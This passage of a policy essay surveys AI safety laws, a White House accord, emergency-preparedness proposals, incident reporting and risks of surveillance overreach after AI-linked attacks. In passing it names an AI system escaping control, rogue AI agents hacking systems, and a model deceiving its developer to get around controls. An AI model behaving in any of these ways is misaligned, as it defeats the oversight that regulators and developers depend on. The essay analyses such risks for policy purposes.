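| California SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | A published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Very small |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 | A published safety plan, faster incident reports | Very small |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Small |
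| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | Very small |

None of these measures limits computing power or makes a company ask permission to train a model. The fines are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and about thirteen minutes of sales for a company that sells $40 billion a year.

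California's SB 53 could cause a real slowdown if a company promised in its plan to stop training under certain conditions, because the law would make that promise enforceable. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on, so the law may not have influenced its decision.

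On the day of the accord, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What drove them

California's law grew out of the failed bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended making companies more open about their safety practices. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, built his next bill around that advice. The new bill mostly required companies to publish safety plans, which the leading ones already did. Anthropic had published the first such plan in 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

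New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the fines by 90%.

The less demanding laws passed, while the strict ones failed or were cut back. This supports a narrower version of the belief that AI regulation must wait for a disaster, in which only strict laws might need one. Illinois complicates even that, because its law requires yearly audits, which were part of a bill Newsom had vetoed less than two years earlier. States may be able to tighten the rules gradually by copying each other's laws and adding to them. But Illinois is an imperfect test, since the governor signed its law after both the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Mythos scare.

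The accord followed a shock, but not an attack. The Straits Times connects it with the disclosures about rogue AI agents and with a backlash against data centres that worried Republicans before the November elections. In the accord, the companies promise to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which fits that account. The federal framework for checking new models before release also began without an attack. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces it to Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do.

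As early as 2023, China required developers to assess many public chatbots before release. No AI disaster preceded this requirement, which is stricter in form than anything American states have passed. The Chinese government mainly wanted to control what the chatbots told people. Zhang and colleagues accept that the rules do much less about catastrophic risks.

By early December 2026, none of the AI-linked attacks had led to a law on AI, so regulation does not always need an attack. It is still unclear whether a law that slows AI development would need an attack, because neither attacks nor ordinary politics have produced such a law in the United States.

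### Emergency plans

Preparation is worthwhile whichever side is right, and a detailed US proposal for it predates all of these laws. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would detect and handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's parameters, and someone bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, they described a plausible scenario and looked for points where officials would notice too late or have no plan.

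They made ten recommendations. Officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies, and people who could recognise an AI emergency would answer a hotline. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. The government would write plans for specific emergencies, agree in advance what would trigger them, and hold drills.

The accord's auditors are weaker than those inspectors because the companies hire them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies must hire an auditor by 31 December but that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. By the end of January the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external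 auditor*.

China has gone further on paper. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and guidelines issued that September sorted AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The country's emergency law divides the work into four phases, which would apply to the station attack roughly as follows:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** the company tests whether its chatbot will help plan a massacre, and agrees with the police on how to report users.
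- **Monitoring and early warning:** its systems flag the man's messages, and a reviewer reads them.
- **Response and rescue:** after the killings, the company preserves his records, closes any other accounts he had, and fixes the flaw he used.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators find out why nobody called the police, and the company changes its rules.

For the last phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that don't assign blame, because staff then speak more honestly. That works well for engineers after a software failure, but it would be hard to sustain after sixty deaths, when the families' lawyers would want every document.

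### Reports and ready bills

Incident reporting gives officials facts before newspapers find them, and it helps officials connect small attacks that look unrelated. European guidance sets a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn from failures the way airlines do. Crash investigators can usually trace an accident to a part or a decision, but when a model misbehaves, the company tends to retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is a serious problem for AI that acts on its own, but it matters less for misuse, where much of the failure may be human. Investigators don't need to understand how a model works to discover that a reviewer read a threat and decided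 not to report it.

Congress also has a draft to work from. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls.

A law prepared in advance may not cover the attack that happens. California's law covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and AI that evades its developer's control. It excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. If the man at the station used a gun, and the chatbot told him little that he couldn't have found in a library, his attack would probably fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The people preparing laws have concentrated on the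 worst attacks, while Brobst and CSIS expect AI mostly to make ordinary ones deadlier.

### Rules that a measurement triggers

Legislators could also use a test result, rather than a disaster, as the trigger for regulation. Under Karnofsky's if-then commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place. People who disagree about how soon models will gain that ability can still agree on what should happen when they do.

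Under such a rule, the developer tests its model at set intervals during training and before release. If the model reaches a first threshold, the developer might have to add better filters and tighter security for the model's parameters. If it reaches a higher one without adequate protections, the developer might have to stop the release or even the training. The rule would affect the pace of development only in that last case. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, so a rule of this kind can work before anyone is hurt.

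A law triggered by a measured effect depends on good measurements, however. Suppose a law applied once AI doubled a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues put the effect between a modest reduction and well over a doubling, so a regulator with that result would not know whether the law applied. A cautious legislature could make the developer prove that its model was below the threshold, but then a small or badly run trial could hold up a company.

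The weakness of voluntary versions is that companies may not follow through. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish plans with thresholds of this kind, and eight of them didn't, according to Zhang and colleagues.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to make much bigger preparations by building an "Off Switch", the legal powers, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are and be able to check what people use them for. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but they argue that even people who don't should want the ability to stop. This argument is persuasive up to a point. Their plan would also cover training, which most post-attack laws do not. But it requires rival governments to cooperate, which no single country can arrange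 by itself.

### When the plan is the danger

Preparation makes it easier to pass a law in a crisis, whether the law is good or bad. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials already wanted before the attacks of September 2001. They suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

Iraq is an awkward precedent because it had not carried out the attacks. If campaigners used sixty deaths at a station to pass a ban they had wanted for other reasons, voters might later feel tricked, and the ban would be easier to repeal. Campaigners would do better to say openly which of their proposals would have helped at the station and which address a different danger.

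Surveillance is the most likely kind of overreach, since police and intelligence agencies also keep proposals ready. One section of the PATRIOT Act let investigators demand business records, and from 2006 the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most people learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

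An equivalent law on chatbots could be more intrusive, because phone records show whom people called, while chat logs contain what they wrote about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Legislators who had just read a killer's chat log might well give the police access to all users' logs.

Emergency rules can also stay secret, as the White House's framework for evaluating new models has. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The conditions under which the government can hold back a product don't need to be secret, although some test questions do because they could help an attacker.

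Without a plan, legislators would still want to act after an attack, and they could pass bad law by using whatever draft was available, perhaps one from a police agency or an AI company. But any draft needs to limit the powers most open to abuse. A power to search chat logs should require a judge's order for a named suspect and expire unless Congress renews it. Duties to test models and report incidents are better made permanent, because one senator can easily end a useful programme when it comes up for renewal, as happened with the chemical plant rules.

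Debating a law before an attack also helps. Californians argued over SB 1047 and SB 53 for much of 2024 and 2025, so opponents had time to find faults and win changes. The House of Commons, by contrast, passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single evening.
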